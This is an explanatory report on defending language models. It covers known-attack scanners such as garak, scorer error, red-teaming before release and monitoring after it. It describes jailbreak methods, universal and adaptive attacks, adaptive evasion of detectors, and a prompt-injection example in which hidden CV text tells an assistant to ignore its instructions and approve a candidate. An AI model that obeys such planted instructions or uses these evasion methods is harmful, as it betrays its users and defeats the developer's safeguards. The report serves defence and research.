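# Defending language models against new attacks: known-attack scanning, red-teaming before release and monitoring after it

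## Kinds of attack and the moments at which a defender can act

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to users' requests. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer them to the public as chat assistants and as agents that browse the web, read files and run software for users. Knowledge that helps a chemistry student or a network engineer can also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, so developers add safeguards, meaning anything that limits misuse of a publicly available model. Some users try to get past these safeguards, and some outsiders try to take control of models that are working for other people. Both groups keep inventing new attacks after a model is released. A developer can test a model against known attacks and search for new ones before release, then monitor for attacks that get through afterward.

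### The layers of a deployed model

The innermost layer of protection is the model itself, which developers train to decline harmful requests, for instance by showing it many examples of refusals. The next layer is classifiers, separate automated systems that label a request or a reply as allowed or harmful and can block it. In the outermost layer, staff and software look for patterns of misuse across an account after a conversation has ended, and may restrict or close the account. Anthropic describes all three layers for its Claude Fable 5 model in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and says that no single one gives perfect defence.

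Developers arrange their defences differently. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a milder intervention than blocking, in which the system adds instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier suspects, say, an attempt to write spam. The system card, or safety report, for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists safety training, a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users, and access that depends on how far the company trusts the user.

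Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", an attack that only just gets past the classifier tends to reach harmless material, but some legitimate requests are refused.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the nonprofit FAR.AI, that anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters the developer has published, can manipulate it directly. The model's own training is then the only remaining defense, and the developer cannot repair the downloaded copy.

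### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output they exist to block. For example, a school might run a homework tutor that must give hints and never finished answers. A pupil who asks for the answer gets a hint, but another pupil gets the answer by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads it aloud, which is a jailbreak. If the same request for a play also works for French and chemistry homework with only the question changed, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different prohibited requests without redesign. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads a team that tests the safeguards of the leading developers, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, as opposed to a single occasion on which a model produced something toxic.

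Testers define "universal" jailbreaks differently. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the word for techniques that work across a range of harmful request categories, and says the institute's testers had found one in every system they had tested. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only behaviour within the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Counts of jailbreaks from different testers are therefore hard to compare, even when the testers use the same word.

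In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing its job, such as a web page, an email or the output of a software tool, and these divert the model from its user's task. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses an AI assistant to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the assistant obeys.

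Prompt injection works because a language model takes in its instructions and the material it must read as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between the two. The title compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into an ordinary form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equally complete fix.

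NIST (2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, because the attacker addresses the model directly. It classes instructions hidden in outside material as indirect prompt injection. The distinction affects the outermost layer of safeguards, where a provider can close accounts. Closing the account used for a jailbreak shuts out the attacker, at least for a while, but the account used in an indirect prompt injection belongs to the victim, and whoever planted the text may have no account to close.

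### What makes an attack new

An attack prompt is a specific piece of text. An attack method is a general technique that can produce any number of prompts. Methods that rest on a similar idea form a family. In the homework example, the exact request for a play is the prompt, using fiction to get the answers is the method, and the family includes role-play and invented scenarios in general. An attack can be new at any of these levels.

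Attackers can reword an attack with almost no effort. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and estimated that they can be validly combined into more than 100 million variants. They rewrote the public material before using it because they expected developers to have blocked the widely shared prompts word for word. They think a jailbreak's mechanism, rather than its wording, carries over from one prompt to the next. Combining building blocks also makes it harder to tell new wording from a new method, and the study recommends that developers test combinations as well as individual building blocks.

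New methods are harder to defend against, and the difficulty seems to depend on how much they differ from old ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks that people shared online over ten months of 2023. A detector that retrained itself every week on its own past judgements kept up with gradual change, but they write that this approach fails when an attack is completely novel.

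Whether an attack method counts as a new family depends on the classification used. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sorts single-message text attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and assigns each attack to exactly one mechanism. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families and treats machine-optimised attacks as a separate dimension. *BELLS-O* (2026) has three categories and leaves out attacks that a program generates by searching against a particular model.

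Results can differ between families of attack in ways that an average would hide. Franco (2026), in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, ran four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, using 7,826 distinct harmful requests. The models stopped nearly all the attacks that only disguise a request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that got through were adaptive, which in this study meant programs that adjust their attempts in repeated rounds.

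### Three defences

A known-attack scan runs an attack library, a stored collection of attack prompts and programs, against a model and scores the replies automatically. A developer can repeat the scan on every new version, but it tests only for attacks that someone has already collected.

In red-teaming, human or automated testers try to break a system's safeguards so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. Before release, this can uncover attacks that are not in any library of known attacks, though it is limited by the testers' time, money and imagination.

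After release, the developer can monitor real use of the model and reports from outsiders for attacks that have succeeded, and then block them. Blocking attacks quickly, based on a few observed examples, is called rapid response.

### The exposure window

Four dates are enough to compare what these defences achieve. Let *u* be the day on which someone other than the developer's testers first uses an attack, *r* the day on which the developer releases the model, *d* the day on which the developer learns that the attack works, and *f* the day on which a fix takes effect. The exposure window is the time during which the attack works on a released model and the developer has not blocked it:

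exposure window = *f* − (the later of *u* and *r*), or zero if the result is negative

If the fix precedes release, the window is zero. The idea of a window comes from software security, where Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure* describes one that stays open until the vendor has patched a flaw and users have installed the patch. Software security also has a precedent for starting the window no earlier than release. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), which sets out a life cycle for software flaws, counts a flaw as existing only once there is some chance of deployment, which excludes internal development and testing.

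If someone first uses an attack 10 days after release, and the developer notices it on day 24 and fixes it on day 31, the window is 31 − 10 = 21 days. The first 14 days are detection lag, the time from the opening of the window until the developer notices the attack. The remaining 7 are repair lag, the time from then until the fix. If the developer knew of the attack before the window opened, the detection lag is zero and the whole window is repair lag. The table shows variations of this example, with release on day 0 and negative numbers for earlier days.

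| Course of events | First use | Noticed | Fixed | Window | Detection lag | Repair lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack after release, found by monitoring | 10 | 24 | 31 | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| Old attack, missing from the scan's library | −60 | 24 | 31 | 31 | 24 | 7 |
| Old attack, found by the scan, fixed late | −60 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Old attack, found by the scan, fixed in time | −60 | −20 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
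| Red team finds the attack before anyone else uses it | 10 | −20 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Old attacks can still work on a new model. *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that 11 jailbreaks from 0DIN's own catalogue worked on Claude Fable 5 on the day the model was released. For each of them, the window opened at release.

Scanning and red-teaming before release can remove the window altogether if the fix is also in place before release. Monitoring can only shorten the detection lag, because there is nothing to observe until someone uses the attack. Outside reports can also shorten the lag if someone reads them, but Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that many developers offer researchers no official way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a report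 to the safety address of SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, and received only an automated reply.

How long a repair takes depends mostly on which layer of defense the developer changes. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest attacks. Developers can update a separate classifier much more often.

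A few cautions apply to any measured window. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh observe that people may never learn when a flaw was first discovered, because the discoverer can keep quiet. The first recorded use may also come well after the first real use, which makes the measured window too short. The fix date depends on what the fix blocks. If a developer blocks one circulating prompt on day 31 and a reworded version works on day 32, the window for that prompt has closed but the window for the method is still open. The length of a window also doesn't reflect severity, so a minor jailbreak and a universal one that both work for three weeks have windows of the same length.

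Hosted models have one advantage over the software of the 1990s, because the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. One of the flaws that Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh traced was in phf, a widely used web server program. Intrusions through it continued for more than two and a half years after the fix came out, because many administrators had not installed it. The problem of unpatched copies is worse for open-weight models, since copies already downloaded may never receive a fix.

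### Coverage

Coverage is the share of attacks on a given list that a defence catches. A defence that catches 95 of 100 listed attacks has 95% coverage of that list. The percentage has no meaning without the list, because nobody knows how many attacks people could invent.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of these classifiers cut the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited output, from 86% to 4.4%. They therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This result applies to the attacks in Anthropic's test and can't be assumed to hold for methods the test left out.

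A defence that stays the same can also lose coverage as attacks change. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their collection and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks in use at first and 5.5% of those in use nine months later. Reports of coverage should therefore give the date of the test as well as the list of attacks tested.

Two studies of Claude Fable 5 show how much the choice of attacks matters. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 jailbreak variants and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most requests in a domain. Because of the cost, they left out adaptive attacks, which search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the live model. Franco included adaptive attacks, and some of them succeeded. The results do not conflict, because Franco counted individual successes rather than universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI says of its own result in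 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the model withstood the attacks it ran, but that this does not certify that it is safe.

Maple and colleagues implemented 12 attacks and report results for 11, which can represent at most 11 of their 17 mechanisms. They state this scope but do not identify the attacks, partly because developers could otherwise train their models on those exact attacks and score well without making the models more robust. Outside readers can see which kinds of attack the benchmark includes but must rely on authorised reviewers for the rest.

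Coverage should also be reported with the share of harmless requests that the defence blocks by mistake, because a system that refuses everything has perfect coverage. For this reason, Piet and colleagues compare detectors at a fixed rate of such mistakes. With 1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged, PromptGuard, an existing detector, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks in their collection, while their own continuously retrained detector missed 0.2%.

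## Scanning with libraries of known attacks

Developers can scan for known attacks with free software or with a private collection of attacks. One of the best-known free scanners is garak, which the chip maker NVIDIA maintains. *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* reports that its library has more than 190 probes, or attack modules, as of version 0.18.0. The probes look for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and also for faults that need no attacker, such as misinformation.

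### How a scan runs

garak splits the work among plug-ins, small programs that a user can swap in and out. A plug-in called a generator connects the scanner to the system under test. That system can be a bare model on the user's own computer, a commercial model that garak reaches over the internet, or a finished application with its own filters and tools. Probes supply the attack prompts. Each probe looks for a single kind of weakness and, according to garak's *Vulnerability probes*, sometimes sends thousands of prompts. The user can add "buffs", which alter the prompts on their way out, for instance by paraphrasing or translating them. Detectors then check the replies for signs that the attack worked.

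According to the reference guide to garak, a normal run begins with the user naming a target and, optionally, particular probes. If the user names no probes, garak runs all those active by default. A coordinating program, the harness, takes the probes one at a time and looks up the detectors for each. It sends the prompts through the generator, collects the replies and passes them to the detectors. An evaluator counts the detectors' results and prints a line for each pairing of probe and detector. A score of 840/840 means that all 840 replies passed. garak also writes a report file that records every attempt and a shorter "hit log" of the successful ones.

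A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak asks for several replies to each prompt, five by default. With only five, the scan will often miss an attack that works only occasionally. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 79% chance in 15.

To compare two versions of a model, a developer runs the same probes on both and looks at the change in each probe's pass rate. According to the garak documentation, a higher pass rate is better, but scores from different probes cannot be meaningfully compared because each probe has its own prompts and its own way of judging replies. A model that passes 95% of one probe and 60% of another may still have its more serious weakness in the first area. The developer also has to use the same version of the scanner for both runs, because a new release of garak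 may add prompts to a probe, which can lower the pass rate even if the model has not changed.

### How a new attack gets into the library

To add an attack to garak, someone has to turn a description of it into a plug-in that sends the prompts, and pair the plug-in with a detector that can recognise when the attack succeeds. Garak's documentation encourages users to try this and says it is easier than it sounds.

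An early example gives a rough idea of how long a new attack can take to reach a scanner. In October 2023, Liu, Xu and colleagues published AutoDAN, a method that generates jailbreak prompts automatically. Safety CLI, a software-security service, keeps a copy of garak's release notes. They list a new AutoDAN probe in a version whose notes end with holiday greetings from the maintainers. piwheels' *garak*, a record of package releases, shows versions on 8 and 20 December 2023, and the greeting suggests the later one. If so, the attack reached garak's users between seven and twelve weeks after publication.

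Users of the packaged version of garak have to wait for the next release to get a new probe, even if a contributor has already finished it. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, lists a release in February 2026, and Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* lists others in May, August and September. Version 0.18.0 was out by early December. Users who don't want to wait can install the development version from the project's public code repository. Even so, a standard scan will probably not include an attack that first appeared a few weeks before a model's release unless the developer's staff add it themselves.

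Software can take over part of this work. For the FAR.AI leaderboard described earlier, a program recombined building blocks that people had taken from published jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that several hundred thousand prompts were generated and sent this way. People still had to work out how each jailbreak functioned, but they didn't have to write a separate module for each variant. Some of garak's probes also write new prompts during the scan, which overlaps with automated red-teaming.

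Other attacks may never enter a public library. For example, a scan can include the jailbreaks in 0DIN's own catalogue only if 0DIN shares them.

### Four scanners in 2024

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared garak with three other free scanners: Giskard (from the company of the same name), PyRIT (from Microsoft) and CyberSecEval (from Meta). All four paired each attack with an evaluator that judged the replies. They differed mainly in where the prompts came from. garak relied mostly on stored prompts. PyRIT used one language model to write prompts for another and could continue an attack over several turns. Giskard mixed the two approaches and tailored some attacks to a description of the application under test. CyberSecEval concentrated on insecure and malicious computer code.

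The team ran the scanners against four models. garak supplied nearly 4,000 of the prompts, several times as many as any other scanner. The table shows the results for the jailbreak prompts on GPT-4o, which was then one of OpenAI's leading models. The margin of error reflects scoring mistakes, which the team estimated by labelling more than a thousand replies by hand.

| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Reported attack success rate on GPT-4o | Margin of error |
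|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

The scanner garak counted more than half of its jailbreaks against GPT-4o as successful, while Giskard counted fewer than one in ten. The tools ran different attacks and used different tests of success, so neither figure is a general jailbreak rate for the model.

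Scoring was the weakest part of all four tools. Garak had the highest error rate, with its evaluator misjudging 37% of the attacks. For one group of garak's attacks on Command R, a Cohere model, the reported success rate was 23% with a margin of error of 26 percentage points, so the true rate could have been between zero and about half.

Some of these errors had simple causes. One keyword-based evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had used it while agreeing to help. Another missed a successful attack because it required a colon that the model had left out. Evaluators that used a language model were more reliable overall but made stranger mistakes. One made up a rule that the reply must offer users a way to report problems, and then failed a model that had correctly refused.

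These results describe old versions. garak had a little over 20 attack-evaluator pairs at the time, and later release notes kept by Safety CLI list a detector that uses a language model as judge. The study is still a useful warning that a scanner's percentage reflects its scorer's errors as well as the model's weaknesses.

### How scoring errors distort a result

A scorer can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or a successful attack as a failure (a false negative). *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 330 hand-labelled replies that GPT-4o mini had given to jailbreak prompts. The test set excluded plain refusals, which nearly every scorer gets right. An attack counted as successful only if the model had understood the harmful question and answered it completely. By that standard, 73 of the 330 attacks (22%) had worked.

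They then ran scorers from earlier studies, and one of their own, on the same replies. They published each scorer's recall (the share of real successes it found) and precision (the share of replies it marked as successes that really were). Readers can use these two figures to calculate the attack success rate each scorer would have reported.

| Scorer | Replies counted as successful attacks | Attack success rate it would report |
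|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | 22% |
| JailMeter | 74 | 22% |
| HarmBench (language model as judge) | 112 | 34% |
| JailbreakRadar | 305 | 92% |
| StrongREJECT | about 27 | 8% |
| I-FSJ | 0 | 0% |

The same replies could therefore yield a reported success rate of 0%, 8%, 34% or 92%. The rates differ partly because the scorers define success differently. JailbreakRadar's scorer also counts indirect, incomplete or fictionalised answers as successes, though the human labellers rejected many of them. A developer who worries about partial help with a dangerous task might reasonably prefer a looser standard, but one that counts 92% of these replies as successes is of little use for distinguishing strong attacks from weak ones.

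Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a scorer's quality. The I-FSJ scorer, which combines a keyword search with a safety classifier, labeled every attack a failure. Its labels still matched the human labels 78% of the time, because 78% of the attacks had failed.

JailMeter has the best results in the table, but its developers built and labelled the test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers on the same 330 replies and on a second collection of 400. Five of the scorers need a general language model as judge, and all five used the same one. JADES, which breaks the harmful question into smaller questions, came first on both collections. JailMeter fell behind both JADES and StrongREJECT on its developers' own data.

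StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 330 replies in Mu's test and on about 81% in Huang and colleagues' test. Mu's scores imply that it would have reported a success rate of about 24%, three times the 8% in the table. The main difference between the two tests was the judge model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, while Mu used a version of Alibaba's Qwen modified not to refuse requests, because an ordinary model may refuse to read harmful text. A scan report should therefore name the model behind the scorer as well as the scoring method.

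Better models make the scoring problem worse. The rate that a scan reports depends on the true rate in this way:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

On the collection of 400 replies, JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes, the lowest share of the six scorers, and its recall works out to about 90% from Mu's figures. Suppose a developer uses a scorer with these error rates on a scan of 20,000 replies, and 1% of the attacks, or 200, really succeeded. The scorer finds 180 of them and adds about 1,150 false alarms, so the scan reports a success rate of 6.6%. If 20% of the attacks had succeeded, the scan would have reported 22.6%, close to the true rate. False alarms can therefore make a scorer useless for comparing two models that resist most attacks, even if it is accurate enough for a weaker model.

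Subtracting the false positive rate from the reported rate, then dividing by recall minus the false positive rate, gives the true rate. When successes are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the result greatly. In the example above, a developer who believed the false positive rate to be 5% instead of 5.8% would calculate a true rate of 1.9% instead of 1%. The error rates also depend on the replies being scored. Most replies in a scan of a well-defended model are probably plain refusals, which scorers judge more accurately than the ambiguous cases that researchers collect, so there may be fewer false positives than in this example.

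Having people read the hits is safer. In the example, staff would read about 1,330 replies to find the 180 real successes, which is tedious but possible. The 20 successes that the scorer missed would remain among more than 18,000 passes that nobody is likely to read.

### What scans catch

Old attacks often keep working on new models, as tests of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek show. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on its R1 model, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). More than a year later, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for FAR.AI in *Security Stress Test*. The model blocked every harmful request that they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had created for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted on social media. Without any changes,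 it succeeded on every request in every domain tested. They estimated that this took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

One stored prompt would have been enough to reveal this before release. A test that used only plain harmful requests would have given the model a perfect score, so a scan needs attacks as well as requests. Testing before release was also unusually important here because V4-Pro is an open-weight model, and DeepSeek cannot repair downloaded copies.

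Developers with a longer record of testing can build a library from the attacks that worked on their earlier models. In regression testing, they rerun these attacks to check that a new version has not reopened an old gap. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, that it was using such tests to make sure all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods remained covered.

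OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that tests of the model together with its safeguards found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks. Testers also tried earlier jailbreaks for cyberattacks and systematic variations on known attacks, but none got the model to complete tasks in ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks.

Developers may have blocked only the popular wordings of an attack, as Timm and colleagues expected, so a scan that uses only those wordings could miss a method that still works. Testing variations of the stored prompts comes closer to measuring whether the defense covers the method itself.

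Developers should also keep rerunning attacks that failed on the previous model, because an attack can start working as models improve. Huang and colleagues tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. Success rates fell overall in newer models, but smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they could not follow the complicated instructions in some jailbreaks and gave muddled answers. NVIDIA's description of garak shows a similar case, in which a more recent GPT model is much more susceptible to one kind of prompt injection than an older, weaker model.

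### What a pass leaves open

A perfect score can mean that the model is robust or that the test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results that help distinguish these cases. OpenAI tested several generations of models on known prompt injection attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services. It also ran stronger versions of these attacks, in largely the same format, against web search and function-calling, which lets a model operate software tools. A score of 1 is perfect.

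| Model | Known attacks through connectors | Stronger attacks through search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | no result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

GPT-5.2 scored only 0.568 on the stronger attacks, although its connector scores alone would have suggested that the problem was almost solved. If the scores are the share of attacks that a model resists, more than four in ten of the stronger attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2, and about one in eleven still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its generation. The two columns differ in setting as well as attack strength, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Still, the attacks in the second column were closely related to those in the first, and resistance carried over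 only in part.

By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting both tests because recent models had saturated them. This makes sense for published comparisons, because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank them. Dropping the attacks from internal regression tests would be harder to justify, for the reasons given above.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran a newer set of 1,810 attacks from its 2026 prompt injection contests. OpenAI reports that, with 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the perfect connector score, and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These attacks were also known by then, so even a good result on one library is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

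Progress on a fixed list can also look larger than it is because of how developers choose the attacks. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company says it expects earlier models to score lower on its fixed jailbreak tests because it chose prompts designed to get past those models. A model can also score well because it trained on the attacks in the test. OpenAI tried to control for this by taking half the prompts in each test from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data. The fixed tests cover only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers and other safeguards present in normal use, so they can't be compared directly with the regression tests, which included those safeguards.

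The Astra results also show what a clean scan can miss. After the old jailbreaks and their variations had failed, OpenAI searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks. The company says it added protections against them.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of the same defence

A scan runs the same attacks against every defence, but a real attacker can change an attack until it gets past a particular defence. A scan therefore gives the average success rate over a fixed list, whereas an adaptive test, which changes the attacks to suit the defence, estimates the highest success rate an attacker can reach with a given amount of effort. A defence can reduce the average to zero and still leave the maximum high.

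JBShield shows how much worse a detector can do against an attack designed to evade it. It monitors a model's internal activity and flags a prompt when it finds signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. Its developers tested it on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and reported that a well-known type of automated attack succeeded 0% of the time. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) redesigned the attack to evade the detector. The redesigned attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one. Against the full JBShield system, which also tries to neutralise the prompts it flags, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating the detector did not remove the weakness.

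According to Derya and Sunar, the original test's 0% result came from attacks that had already been modified to weaken the signals JBShield relies on. The strength of an adaptive test depends on the skill of the people adapting the attacks, and a defence's developers may not be the best people to break it.

Derya and Sunar also built their own detector. It distinguished their new attack from ordinary prompts with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then attacked the detector with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing power. This result is more informative than the earlier 0% because it includes the computing power needed as well as the success rate. Someone else may still find a better attack, though.

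Schwinn and Geisler attacked Circuit Breakers, a training-based defence, with a 100% success rate on both models its developers had released. They needed only three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation.

Such results apply most directly to open-weight models. Derya and Sunar's attack needs access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted model don't have, so their percentages probably overstate the danger to a service like ChatGPT. Attackers on hosted models can still adapt by trial and error. OpenAI tests this separately by having attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt up to a set limit. That limit has a large effect on the score, since a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

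### Are known attacks enough to worry about?

Even so, scanning is arguably the most useful of the three defences for its price. Scans cost little and give repeatable results, and most people who misuse a model will probably copy a jailbreak from the internet instead of inventing one. If so, a scan tests for the kind of attack a model will face most often.

Some evidence supports this view. In July 2026, testers for FAR.AI's leaderboard used known techniques and new combinations of them to find universal jailbreaks for two of the four leading models they tested, at under $300 each. Finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58. Some of the successful attacks used building blocks that a person could find online in about 15 minutes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences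 already exist. Publicly shared jailbreaks also seem to change slowly, since the detector that Piet and colleagues never updated lost only a few points of coverage in nine months.

The argument is weaker for determined attackers. A person who wants help with a weapon may not stop when the popular jailbreaks fail, and needs only one attack that works. FAR.AI found that for some models, expertise in jailbreaking increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Once a skilled attacker posts a new jailbreak, anyone can also copy it, as happened with the DeepSeek-V3.2 jailbreak. The share of users who rely on known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a single new one could do.

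If a scan finds a failure and someone confirms it by reading the model's reply, the model has a gap that an amateur could find, which is a strong reason to delay release. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the listed attacks did not work in a limited number of tries, according to a fallible scorer. Rubinlake similarly recommends garak as a baseline before release but warns that its scores are not enough to decide whether to ship.

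A scan takes little effort, so a developer can run it repeatedly while a model is still in training, when there is time to fix any weaknesses it reveals. Scanning early also keeps human testers from spending their limited hours rediscovering jailbreaks that are already on the internet.

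## Red-teaming by people before release

Human testers can change their approach each time an attack fails. Their time is expensive, so a developer has to decide in advance which harms they should focus on, what counts as a successful attack and how much they can see of the safeguards. The same model can look strong or weak depending on these decisions.

### How an exercise runs

Red-teaming starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the language model, what they want and which steps they would need help with. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Its cyber scenarios included an intrusion into industrial control systems and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. For biology, the company worked with outside experts to map the stages of acquiring or modifying a known respiratory virus. Developers can use such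 a map to find where a refusal would most obstruct an attacker, and testers can then attack the safeguards there.

The threat model is also why most of these exercises look for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI worries less about a jailbreak that works for one request, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Without a universal jailbreak, an attacker would need a new one for each step. If each took half an hour to find, finding enough for a 100-step task would take 50 hours, whereas an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. OpenAI expects the actual effort to grow faster than the number of steps, and the quality of the model's work to fall. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept universal jailbreaks as the priority but also counted narrower ones that helped with an important step towards severe harm.

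Next, the developer prepares test requests and a marking guide that defines a harmful answer, and decides what a jailbreak must achieve to count. For GPT-5.6, a private tester's jailbreak had to produce prohibited output on several requests. OpenAI used this only as a first filter, then tried the candidate attacks on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two cybersecurity benchmarks with long tasks. It did so because it most wanted to block jailbreaks that keep working throughout a long task. For Astra, a jailbreak also had to leave the model able to do the work, since a jailbreak that makes the model incompetent is of little use to a criminal.

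The developer also decides what the testers may see. With an ordinary account, they see only what the public sees, an answer or a refusal. In grey-box testing, they also get some inside information. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave testers a special connection that behaved like the product but also showed, in real time, how the classifiers had labelled each message. The testers could also read the reasoning of the safety monitor, a second model that decides whether a reply breaks OpenAI's rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had the exact wording of those rules.

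The institute had even deeper access in an earlier project on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. The institute's staff received versions of the models without some of their guardrails. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that the testers could attack the others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

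Because grey-box testers don't have to guess which layer caused a refusal, they can probably find more weaknesses in the same number of hours than testers who see only the refusal. Their tests are less realistic, though, because an ordinary attacker would not have this information.

The amount of testing varies widely. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns against its biological safeguards in 2025, while a single expert may break a weaker system within a few hours.

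Testers then give the developer their findings, ideally with a complete record of each attack so that staff can reproduce it. In the 2025 project, the institute's team attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the team attacked again. The two sides met about once a week from May until GPT-5's release in August. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further.

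Some of the faults the testers found were in the product's configuration and had little to do with the model. They could let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation, and a scan of the model alone would have missed them.

People can also find combinations of weaknesses that look harmless separately. In 2025, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. They first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but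 did this red-teaming after its release.

The last step is to retest the same configuration that the public will get, because a fix can fail, block only the reported wording or introduce a new fault.

### Bug bounties

Contracted testers are usually paid whether or not they find anything, while bug bounty participants are paid only for results. Anyone may enter a public bounty, but in a private one the developer chooses the participants and usually asks them to keep their findings confidential.

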